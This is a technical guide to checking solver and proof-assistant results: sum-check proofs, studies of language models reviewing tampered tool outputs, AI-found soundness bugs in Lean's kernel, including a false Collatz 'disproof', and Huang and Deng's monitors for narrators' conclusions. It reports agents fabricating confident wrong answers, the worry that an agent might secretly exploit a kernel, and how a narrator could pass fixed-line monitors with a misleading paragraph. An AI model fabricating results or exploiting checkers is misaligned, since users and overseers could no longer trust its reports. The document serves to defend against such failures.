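When each variable is 0 or 1, g is 1 if all five clauses hold and 0 otherwise. The sum of g over the 16 assignments is therefore the number that satisfy the formula, and "unsatisfiable" means that the sum is 0.

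In the first round, the prover replaces r with an unknown X, sums g over the eight settings of the other variables, and sends the result, X − X². The verifier confirms that the values of this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum, 0. It then picks a random value for r, here 5, and evaluates the polynomial there, which gives −20. The prover must now justify −20 in the same way, with r fixed at 5 and f as the unknown.

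| Unknown | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Must add up to | Random value | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | X − X² | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 | −20 |
| f | 5(5X − 4)(1 − X) | −20 and 0 | −20 | 2 | −30 |
| t | 30(2X − 1)(1 − X) | −30 and 0 | −30 | 3 | −300 |
| c | 150X(1 − 3X) | 0 and −300 | −300 | 4 | −6,600 |

Finally, the verifier calculates g(5, 2, 3, 4) itself and gets −6,600, so it accepts. A prover that falsely claimed one satisfying assignment would have to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so each round's random value would almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim, and the verifier's final calculation would expose the last one. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime p and choose each random value from p possibilities. Over these four rounds, a false claim escapes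 detection with probability at most 8/p.

With n variables, the verifier needs n rounds instead of having to add up 2ⁿ terms. *Fast Sum-Check Proving* credits this result to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992. The prover still has to add up all the terms, so practical systems apply the protocol to the record of the program's run, which is usually far shorter than the list of all assignments. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys the techniques that make this fast.

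The best cost figures come from Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers all re-execute each new block of transactions. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) wants the computers to verify proofs instead. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, April 2026) reported an average of 4.4 seconds and $0.01 per block on 16 graphics processors, with proofs under 300 kilobytes. A later version takes 2.4 seconds, according to its developer, Axiom. Boundless, a company in the same business, points out that such prices leave out idle machines, spare capacity and staff. A block is also a short computation, which ordinary computers re-execute as it arrives. A solver can run for hours on a hard problem, and proving that run would cost far more.

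The guarantee holds only if the proof system is secure. Sun's system offers 100 bits of security, so forging a proof should take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) has set a target of 128 bits because somebody who can forge a proof "can forge anything".

Even a perfect proof shows only that the program ran as written. If a bug makes z3 wrongly answer "unsatisfiable", a proof of that run is still valid. This option makes sense when the user trusts the program but not the computer it ran on. The most useful program to run this way is a sound checker. A user who cannot store a certificate of many terabytes could then receive a short proof that the checker accepted it.

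### Ask a language model to review the result

A language model can review almost any answer without special preparation, but this takes one or more extra calls. Several recent experiments have measured how well such review works when a tool returns a wrong result.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested two Claude models on 31 mathematical problems, with tools such as a calculator and an equation solver. In half of the trials, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one. For example, the false result for x² − 11x + 24 = 0 gave the root 8 but left out the root 3. The table shows how often the final answer was right when a false result reached the model.

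| Type of review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| The same model must reconsider its answer | 100% | 100% |
| The model may call a fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| The model may call a different mathematical test | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The fresh reviewer was another copy of the model that received only the problem and the disputed result. It helped little because the models called it in 7 of 54 trials. They got all seven of those trials right, but they may have called the reviewer mainly when the error was obvious. A system that relies on review should therefore require it.

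The 100% figures are probably too optimistic for solver results. The problems were easy enough to do in one's head, and each cell of the table covers fewer than 30 trials. In 11 of the 55 trials where the model was required to reconsider, it repeated the same tool call and received the correct value, because the hidden program had interfered only once. Repeating the call usually won't help when a solver has a bug, because the solver will give the same wrong answer again.

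*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) examined this difference. Agents answered questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue, while a hidden program altered what their tools returned. The alterations lowered the success rate of agents running a GPT model by 26 to 39 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a single alteration, the success rate was 89% for one run, 90% when a second run checked the first answer, and 100% when the second run started afresh. The gap between 90% and 100% may partly reflect the automatic scoring, since human graders found no difference between the two methods on a subset of 20 tasks.

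The data available to the second run mattered most. In a separate test with public tables, every first answer was wrong. When the second run received correct data, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. When it received the same false data as the first run, none of the 48 in either group did. A reviewer of a solver result therefore needs the original formula and a different tool, or it will probably repeat the error.

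Starting the reviewer in a fresh session has a smaller effect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs, and scored reviews by combining the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in that same session scored 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that a second round increased false alarms by 62% in another test.

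Models are better at noticing error messages than wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that, in 1,920 trials, agents reacted to an explicit error 91.3% of the time but to a plausible wrong value 58.8% of the time. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. A wrong "unsatisfiable" has the same form as a correct one, so it is the kind of error agents often miss.

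Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so better models do not make review reliable. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as judges of one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. One reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak model often contradicted itself, while the strong model's wrong solutions were consistent throughout. The pattern held across nearly all the reviewers, though these models are now old.

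Reviewers in that study often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct answer, the reviewer's own solution contained a mistake. A reviewer given only "unsatisfiable" can do little except solve the problem again, so review becomes a less reliable form of recomputation. Lu and colleagues found that review helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual knowledge, but their logic puzzles asked for a complete solution, which a program can test without error.

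A model can also correctly reject an answer and then use it anyway. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, first asked models to judge proposed answers, then offered them the same answers while they solved the problem. On problems with logical constraints, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. They were also more easily persuaded by errors they were likely to make themselves. If a reviewer rejects a result, an ordinary program should therefore withhold it, rather than let the language model explaining the result decide.

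A check will reject some correct answers. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, first used a model to veto invented answers. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 stopped wrong answers and 39 stopped correct ones. They then moved most of the final check into code that checks whether the answer's values appear in the tool output and recalculates totals. Together with a model that monitored each step, this cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. It helped less when a tool returned only part of the data; the rate then fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one such run, an agent received half of the rows and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Recalculating the total wouldn't catch this error, because the same rows would give $32,000 again.

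Model review is therefore worth using as a filter when no stronger check is available, preferably with a reviewer from another model family. If the reviewer rejects an answer, that is a good reason to run another solver or ask a person. An approved answer may still be wrong, and there is no known upper bound on the probability of that.

### When to say that an answer is unchecked

An answer is unchecked if a solver bug could have made it wrong and nothing run afterwards puts a known limit on that risk.

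| What the system completed | What it may tell the user |
|---|---|
| Tried every case | Checked |
| Passed 20 rounds of Freivalds' test | Checked, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that a wrong product would pass |
| Two solvers agreed | Unchecked, but a second solver gave the same answer |
| Verified a proof of the solver's run | Unchecked, but the named program did produce this answer |
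| A language model approved | Unchecked, but a language model found no error |
| The check failed to finish | Unchecked, with the reason |

The program that runs the checks, not the narrator, should set this label. Across the four models that Kaynar and colleagues tested, 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident wrong answer. Telling the models to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the average rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help when a tool returned partial data, because the models did not detect the gap.

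## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A checker is also a program, and a bug like those Philipp found in three proof checkers can cause a wrong answer to be labeled "checked". Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that for many years people found very few such bugs in Lean's checkers. In 2026, language models became very good at finding them.

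### What a check depends on

When a checker accepts the refutation of the payroll clauses, the result is right only if every part of the checker's trusted base works.

| Part | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Logic | A rule of inference allows a false conclusion |
| Code | The program applies a good rule wrongly or skips a test |
| Parser | The program reads a different formula from the one in the file |
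| Compiler and runtime | The source code is right, but the program that runs behaves differently |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes a value |
| Identity of the files | The certificate belongs to a different formula from the user's |

The parser is easy to overlook, but a bug in it can make the checker accept a wrong answer. SAT solvers usually read a text file in which each clause is a list of numbers ending in 0. With the emergency exception, the first payroll clause is "-1 2 5 0", where 5 stands for e. The format allows a clause to continue on the next line. If the 5 is on a new line and the parser wrongly ends the clause at the line break, it reads two clauses, (¬r∨f) and (e). The old refutation then passes, even though the real formula is satisfiable and a contractor with emergency access can read the files.

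The 25-line Python program that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues published to illustrate their checking algorithm takes a single file that lists both the original clauses and the derivation. A three-line file containing (r), (¬r) and the empty clause therefore passes the check, whatever formula the user sent to the solver. Another program has to compare the listed clauses with the user's formula.

The program also uses a Python assertion to test that each clause in a step has only one way left to be true. Python skips assertions when it starts with the option "-O", which makes the 25-line program unsound. It can then accept the old payroll refutation for the rules with the emergency exception.

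A proof that a program's source code is correct does not cover the other software the program relies on to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of a compression program that had been verified in Lean. The test exposed a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

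### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The code had no gaps, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main independent checker for Lean.

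Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. A proof of False can be used to prove any statement, so the "disproof" was no evidence about the conjecture. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

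Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "proof that 2 + 2 = 4". The kernel accepts a proof by confirming that its type matches the theorem, so it must never accept an expression of one type where another is required. The missing check was in the code for new data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel replaces such a definition with a simpler auxiliary one. If the data did not use one of the type's parameters, that parameter disappeared in the replacement, and the kernel never checked the value supplied for it. A value of the wrong type there was enough to prove a contradiction.

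nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts one field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. Kumar's proof placed an expression with this flaw exactly where the official kernel never looked. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

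Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesizes that models had become strong enough to find both bugs. Some observers worried that an AI agent might secretly exploit the kernel instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

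Lean's front end, which turns source code into input for the kernel, would have caught the wrong type. The "disproof" bypassed the front end by running a program during compilation that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some suggested restricting such programs. De Moura objects that an attacker could also write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

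### The bugs that followed

Six days before Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, a point release fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

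After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search led to six more fixes, and nanoda caught all of the bugs they fixed.

The search continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove False. Selsam reported all three using OpenAI's internal models.

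| Error | Location | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | Kernel | nanoda rejected both exploits |
| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed it was not | Kernel | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| A counter in memory management could overflow | Runtime | Not affected |

The first error came from how the kernel stored the results of its equality test to save time. The test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes misses equal ones. The kernel stored successful comparisons in groups, so after confirming A = B and B = C it also treated A and C as equal, even where testing them directly would have failed. A crafted input used these inconsistent results to create a rule whose behaviour didn't match its type. The kernel now stores each pair separately.

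The third error was in Lean's runtime, although the logic and the checking code were both right. The runtime counts how many places use each object so that it can free the memory once nothing uses it. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the 32-bit counter overflow. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, which the attacker could exploit to prove False. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could also make Lean unsound in rare cases.

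All three routes need deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary mathematician is very unlikely to find one by accident. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which is a sensible default for a system that accepts proofs from a language model.

Other proof assistants have similar problems. Claude helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the way its kernel handles pattern matching with recursive functions. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

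### Whether a second checker helps

Two days after the Collatz bug became public, Paulson used it to argue against Lean's safeguard against errors, which is to store each proof as a complete object so that other programs can recheck it. These objects take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also accepted the faulty proof.

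Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Robin Milner showed half a century ago that a programming language can ensure that only a kernel's inference rules create theorems, which makes stored proofs unnecessary. Developers can then derive recursive functions and data types from a few axioms outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. These derivations are laborious, and Paulson thinks this is why the designers of some systems put the features in the kernel instead. Lean's faulty code for nested data types is an example of the risk of doing so.

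De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, added that nanoda had caught all the further bugs found with OpenAI's help. However, nanoda missed one of the bugs on the September list. In total, an up-to-date nanoda was vulnerable to one of ten bugs (the Collatz bug, the six fixed later and the three from September).

That is good evidence for running a second checker, although it doesn't quite meet Paulson's challenge. Paulson asked for an error that had slipped through in practice, and these false proofs came from people looking for bugs. The ten are also not a random sample. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in two programs, but somebody who searches for input that both accept can combine the bugs, as the Collatz "disproof" did.

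Independence also depends on where the second checker's code comes from. The checker lean4lean, which is written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code.

The two positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Breitner wrote a tool, lean-inductive-models, that rebuilds Lean's data types from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions follow the expected rules. This is much like the derivation work Paulson recommends, done outside the kernel. The tool also rejected both exploits of the equality bug.

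### Checkers with a proof of correctness

A proof that the checker is sound covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. For SAT, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote their checking algorithm in Coq and proved that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever the algorithm accepts. They then used Coq to generate an OCaml program from the algorithm. This program usually took about as long as the standard unverified checker.

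Because of the proof, users don't have to trust that the algorithm is correct, but they still have to trust Coq's kernel, the tool that generates the OCaml program, the OCaml compiler, and any unverified code that reads the files. The seven Rocq bugs are a small concern here because they would matter only if the soundness proof happened to depend on one of them, which is unlikely for a proof written in good faith.

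Lean is harder to verify because its logic has to support nearly all of mathematics. Mario Carneiro has worked for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but in the summer of 2026 the proof did not yet cover the part with the Collatz bug. De Moura notes that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

Breitner first tried a program that used set theory to justify each step of each proof, much as a solver justifies an answer with a certificate, instead of proving a checker correct once. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof of consistency under Breitner's close supervision.

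The proof interprets Lean's types as sets and a proof of a statement as a member of that statement's set. False corresponds to the empty set. Everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, so it can never accept a proof of False. This rules out programming errors in the checking algorithm and flaws in Lean's logic, provided that set theory is consistent.

The guarantee did not make the checker slower. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

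Relying on the proof that con-leche is consistent is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checks that proof. An undiscovered kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But other programs can check the same proof, and both nanoda and lean4lean accept the con-leche project, which is a test case in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers.

A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. Using both checkers therefore gives protection that two ordinary kernels lack, because the shared algorithm has been proved correct and the software underneath differs.

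### Several kernels and a sandbox

Building a Lean project runs programs that the project contains. These can do anything an ordinary program can, so a malicious project could alter the kernel or replace the file that contains the intended theorem. The command "lake check", introduced in Lean 4.35.0, therefore works in a sandbox, which restricts what programs can do to the rest of the computer. It exports the finished proofs as plain data and rechecks the data with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the option "--paranoid", it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

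Another tool, comparator, checks that the theorem is the intended one. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge exactly. This catches, for example, a project that redefines a symbol so that an easy theorem looks like a famous one.

| Measure | What it removes | What remains |
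|---|---|---|
| A second, independently written kernel | Bugs in only one of the kernels | Shared bugs, combined bugs, outdated versions |
| con-leche | Errors in the checking algorithm and in Lean's logic | Set theory, Lean's compiler and runtime, hardware |
| con-ron as well | Bugs that only Lean's compiler or runtime has | Set theory, hardware |
| Sandbox and export | Interference by programs in the project | Flaws in the sandbox or the export tool |
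| comparator | A substituted theorem or definition | Errors in the challenge file or in comparator |

Checking a proof with more kernels does not automatically make the result much more trustworthy. In the Arena's current round, 9 of the 36 checkers accept at least one of 97 invalid proofs. None of the five that ship with Lean accepts any, although con-leche and con-ron decline three of the proofs. Most of these tests are small, and they cover only errors that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than a proof of correctness.

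Size is the main practical limit. Exporting the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis produced a 62-gigabyte file. At that ratio, a project of 50 million lines would produce about 180 gigabytes, and a billion lines about 3.6 terabytes. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion. He acknowledges that the current method for external kernels does not scale to these sizes. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would recheck only the parts that changed.

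### A procedure for checking a Lean proof

Buzzard's post on Xena lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially AI-generated code: whether the formal statement means what its authors claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. The six steps below answer the last three. The Riemann Hypothesis is a good example because Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented most of the work on the day of the announcement in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

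Users should write the challenge file before opening the proof, and it should import only trusted libraries. The challenge file for the Riemann Hypothesis imported only Mathlib. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, carries a warning to users of comparator not to compile the submitted proof beforehand, because doing so could compromise the challenge file.

**2. Build the project in a sandbox.** The build should use the Lean version that the project specifies and finish without errors. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem. In a typical project, Lean compiles only the files that a root file imports, directly or indirectly, so a broken proof in any other file causes no error.

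Sutherland's build compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof. He also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Large projects need powerful computers. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

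The version of Lean matters even for small projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files that support claims on that website. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release, and only one of the 25 sets of instructions for readers named a version.

**3. Lean can list the axioms that the theorem uses.** Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, should list nothing except the standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. Any other name is an extra assumption that somebody has to examine.

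A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this step is necessary. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Combining the two results gives a contradiction. Lean's editor displayed the check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. The kernel had no bug, because the proof explicitly assumed that the compiled code was right, and the list showed this assumption as a fourth axiom.

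Axiom use has to be checked for the particular theorem, because the list of axioms that "lake check" also prints covers everything in the export. Artificial Wasteland ran it on a theorem that uses no axioms, and it printed all three standard ones. A list with only the standard axioms still rules out extra assumptions, but it does not show which theorem uses which axiom. The axioms a theorem depends on can also change between Lean releases. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight of the site's theorems began to depend on Classical.choice, although nobody had edited them.

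One check is to compare the theorem with the challenge. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities did this with two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche.

**5. Current versions of several kernels should check the exported proof.** The record should distinguish between accepted, rejected, declined and unfinished checks. All except "rejected" occurred on the first day of checking the Riemann proof.

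| Kernel | Outcome by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file; five needed a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined, because they did not support one data type in the proof |
| Official kernel, on the full export | Unfinished |

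The official kernel had already accepted the files one by one, and its run on the full export succeeded by the next day. A "declined" result neither confirms a proof nor counts as evidence against it, and a summary that counted only rejections would have left it out. If any kernel rejects a proof that others accept, the system should withhold the label "checked" until someone finds out why.

**6. Publishing the exported proof, the versions and the file hashes lets others repeat the check.** A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Sutherland published hashes for the export, the challenge and all 175,187 compiled files, so anyone can confirm that they are checking the same proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, so a hardware fault or a compromised computer is very unlikely to explain the result.

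Most of these steps also apply to a SAT refutation. The system should store a hash of the payroll formula before calling the solver, so that it can confirm that the checker reads the same file. Testing the checker with a certificate it should reject, such as the old payroll refutation, is also useful. That refutation is invalid for the rules that include emergency access, so a checker that accepts it with those rules is not sound.

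## Writing the explanation from the checked result

After the checker accepts the payroll refutation, the officer still needs an answer in plain English. A complete answer has a conclusion (whether a contractor can read the files), reasons (the rules that settle the question) and a scope (what the answer covers). An ordinary program can write the conclusion and most of the scope. The reasons are harder to write because the solver's derivation is often unreadable.

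### Three narrations of the payroll result

All three texts below report the same checked verdict, "unsatisfiable", on the original five clauses.

| Narration | Text |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "No. Under the three access rules, no contractor can read payroll files. Anyone who can read them is in Finance, and everyone in Finance is vetted, but contractors are not vetted." |
| Wrong conclusion | "The verdict is 'unsatisfiable', and the checker confirmed it. Nothing satisfies the conditions for keeping contractors out, so yes, a contractor can read payroll files." |
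| Right conclusion, invented reason | "No. Only Finance staff can read payroll files, and contractors cannot join Finance because their contracts are too short." |

The narration with the wrong conclusion states the verdict correctly but wrongly describes the formula as being about a contractor who is kept out, when the formula is about one who has access.

The invented reason is harder to spot because most of the text around it is right. The rules do imply that no contractor is in Finance, but the reason is vetting, and no rule mentions contract length. An officer who believed this explanation might expect a contractor with a longer contract to qualify.

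### The conclusion

Huang and Deng analyse how a program, called a monitor, could catch a wrong conclusion. They compare three monitors:

- The verdict monitor tests whether the verdict that the narrator restates matches the checked one.
- The consistency monitor tests whether the narrator's conclusion follows from the restated verdict.
- The conclusion monitor decodes the checked verdict and tests whether the narrator's conclusion matches the result.

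| Answer when the checked verdict is "unsatisfiable" | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so no contractor can" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Unsatisfiable, so a contractor can" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Satisfiable, so a contractor can" | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "Satisfiable, so no contractor can" | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

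Huang and Deng call "Unsatisfiable, so a contractor can" a stealthy failure. The verdict monitor cannot detect it, because a faithful answer restates the same verdict. "Satisfiable, so a contractor can" is a compliant failure. The consistency monitor cannot distinguish it from a faithful report of the opposite verdict. The conclusion monitor detects both failures.

The conclusion monitor also accepts "Satisfiable, so no contractor can", an answer that misreports the verdict but reaches the right conclusion. Together, the verdict and consistency monitors would reject this answer and still catch every wrong conclusion, because a conclusion that follows from a correctly restated verdict must be right.

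The conclusion monitor has to compute the right conclusion before it can compare the model's conclusion with it. A program that has the right conclusion can print it, so the model does not need to write one. Huang and Deng prove that a complete monitor exists exactly when there is an enforcer, a program that can replace the model's conclusion with the correct one. If the formalisation, the verdict and the decoding rule are right, the printed conclusion is right whatever text an attacker has planted in the narrator's input. In Huang and Deng's experiments, warnings in the narrator's prompt made wrong conclusions rarer but did not eliminate them.

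The argument for printing the conclusion is stronger than the argument for monitoring it, because a monitor must first find the conclusion in the text, and the proof assumes that it reads the conclusion correctly. A program could do this easily in the experiments because the prompt required each answer to end with a "Verdict" line and a "Conclusion" line in fixed wording. Ordinary prose is harder to interpret. For example, "Contractors are normally kept out of payroll files, although there are ways in" has no clear yes or no, and a language model that tried to extract one would make errors of its own.

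Fixed lines also leave the text above them unchecked. A narrator could write a paragraph describing how contractors get access and then end with the correct two lines, and all three monitors would accept the answer. Similarly, an enforcer guarantees the "No" at the top of the page, but the paragraph below may still support "yes".

The method works only when the verdict determines the answer to the question. "Optimal value 11" translates to "the highest possible profit is 11", and a lookup table can turn the numbers in a tour into city names. But no verdict on the payroll formula determines the answer to "How should we change our access policy?", so an enforcer has no answer to print. Even when the conclusion is certain to be right, the narration with the invented reason still passes.

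### Finding the reasons

The explanation can take its reasons from the refutation, since the checker has confirmed every step. This works well for the payroll rules, where the refutation has four short steps with plain meanings, but most refutations are much harder to read.

*Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle in which the player shades squares in a grid of numbers so that no number appears unshaded twice in a row or column, no two shaded squares share an edge, and the unshaded squares form one connected region. z3's proof that the solution is unique was 82,438 characters long for one 5-by-5 grid and more than four million for a 25-by-25 grid.

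In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) explain why such proofs are hard for people to read, even though a checker can verify them. Before solving, software rewrites the user's constraints in a simpler form and often adds auxiliary variables that mean nothing to the user. The solver may then derive long clauses about these variables and record steps that the final contradiction does not need.

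Even a short refutation can mislead a narrator. The payroll refutation starts by supposing that some contractor can read payroll files, and its intermediate lines, such as "the person is vetted", describe this impossible person. That step is valid, but a narrator that tells the officer "the contractor is vetted" states the opposite of the third rule. The correct wording is "such a contractor would have to be vetted".

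#### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets

A shorter explanation can leave out the steps and list only the premises. A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but becomes satisfiable if any one of them is removed. In optimisation, it is usually called an "irreducible infeasible subsystem".

The five payroll clauses form an MUS, so each of the three rules is necessary for the "no". Without the rule that Finance staff are vetted, for example, an unvetted contractor in Finance could read the files. A complete explanation therefore mentions all three rules. If the policy also had 50 rules about doors and laptops, they would not be in the MUS.

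A simple way to find a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is to try removing each constraint in turn. If the remaining constraints are still unsatisfiable, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This takes one solver call per constraint.

The order in which the method tries to remove clauses can change the result. Suppose the formula again contains the handbook's misread sentence "everyone is vetted", as the clause (t). If the method tries to remove (t) first, it succeeds, and the original five clauses remain. If it tries (t) last, by then it has already removed the two rules about Finance and the clause (r), and it ends with (t), (¬c∨¬t) and (c).

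Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, note that the number of such subsets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. They recommend the smallest one because short explanations are easier to understand. But in the payroll example, the smallest subset gives the worthless reason that there are no contractors, so the system should run the emptiness test before it explains anything.

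An MUS can also help a person find a mistranslation. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that shows the MUS to the model that wrote the formula. The model must either correct a constraint that misstates the problem or leave the constraints unchanged because the problem itself has no solution. The officer has the same choice when reading the three payroll rules, and is much more likely than the model to know about emergency access.

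When many premises conflict, a reader given only a list of them still has to work out how. Bleukx and colleagues therefore turn the solver's proof into a sequence of small steps, each of which uses a few of the user's own constraints to establish a simple fact. Their program removes steps about auxiliary variables, replaces the solver's rewritten constraints with the originals, discards unused steps, and looks for the smallest set of reasons for each remaining step. Even the slowest version was at least ten times faster than the previous method. The explanations can still be long. For Sudoku puzzles with no solution, their best version averaged about 63 steps, compared with 37 for the previous method.

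#### Explaining why an alternative is worse

A "satisfiable" verdict needs no minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), since the witness shows that the constraints can be met. An "optimal" verdict is harder to explain, and users often want to know why the solver did not return a different solution. Lera-Leri and colleagues answer this question by creating a contradiction. They add the user's alternative to the original constraints, require the result to be at least as good as the optimum, and use the solver to check whether all of these can hold together.

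Take the original workshop problem, where the best plan makes three batches of the first product and one of the second and earns 11. The manager asks why the plan doesn't include two batches of the second product. The system adds y ≥ 2 and 3x + 2y ≥ 11, and the solver finds a contradiction with this MUS:

x + y ≤ 4, y ≥ 2, 3x + 2y ≥ 11.

Multiplying the first limit by three and subtracting the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12 − 2 = 10. The narrator can therefore write, "The workshop can make only four batches in total. With at least two of the second product, it would earn at most 10 instead of 11." The limit x ≤ 3 is not in the MUS, so it should not appear in the explanation.

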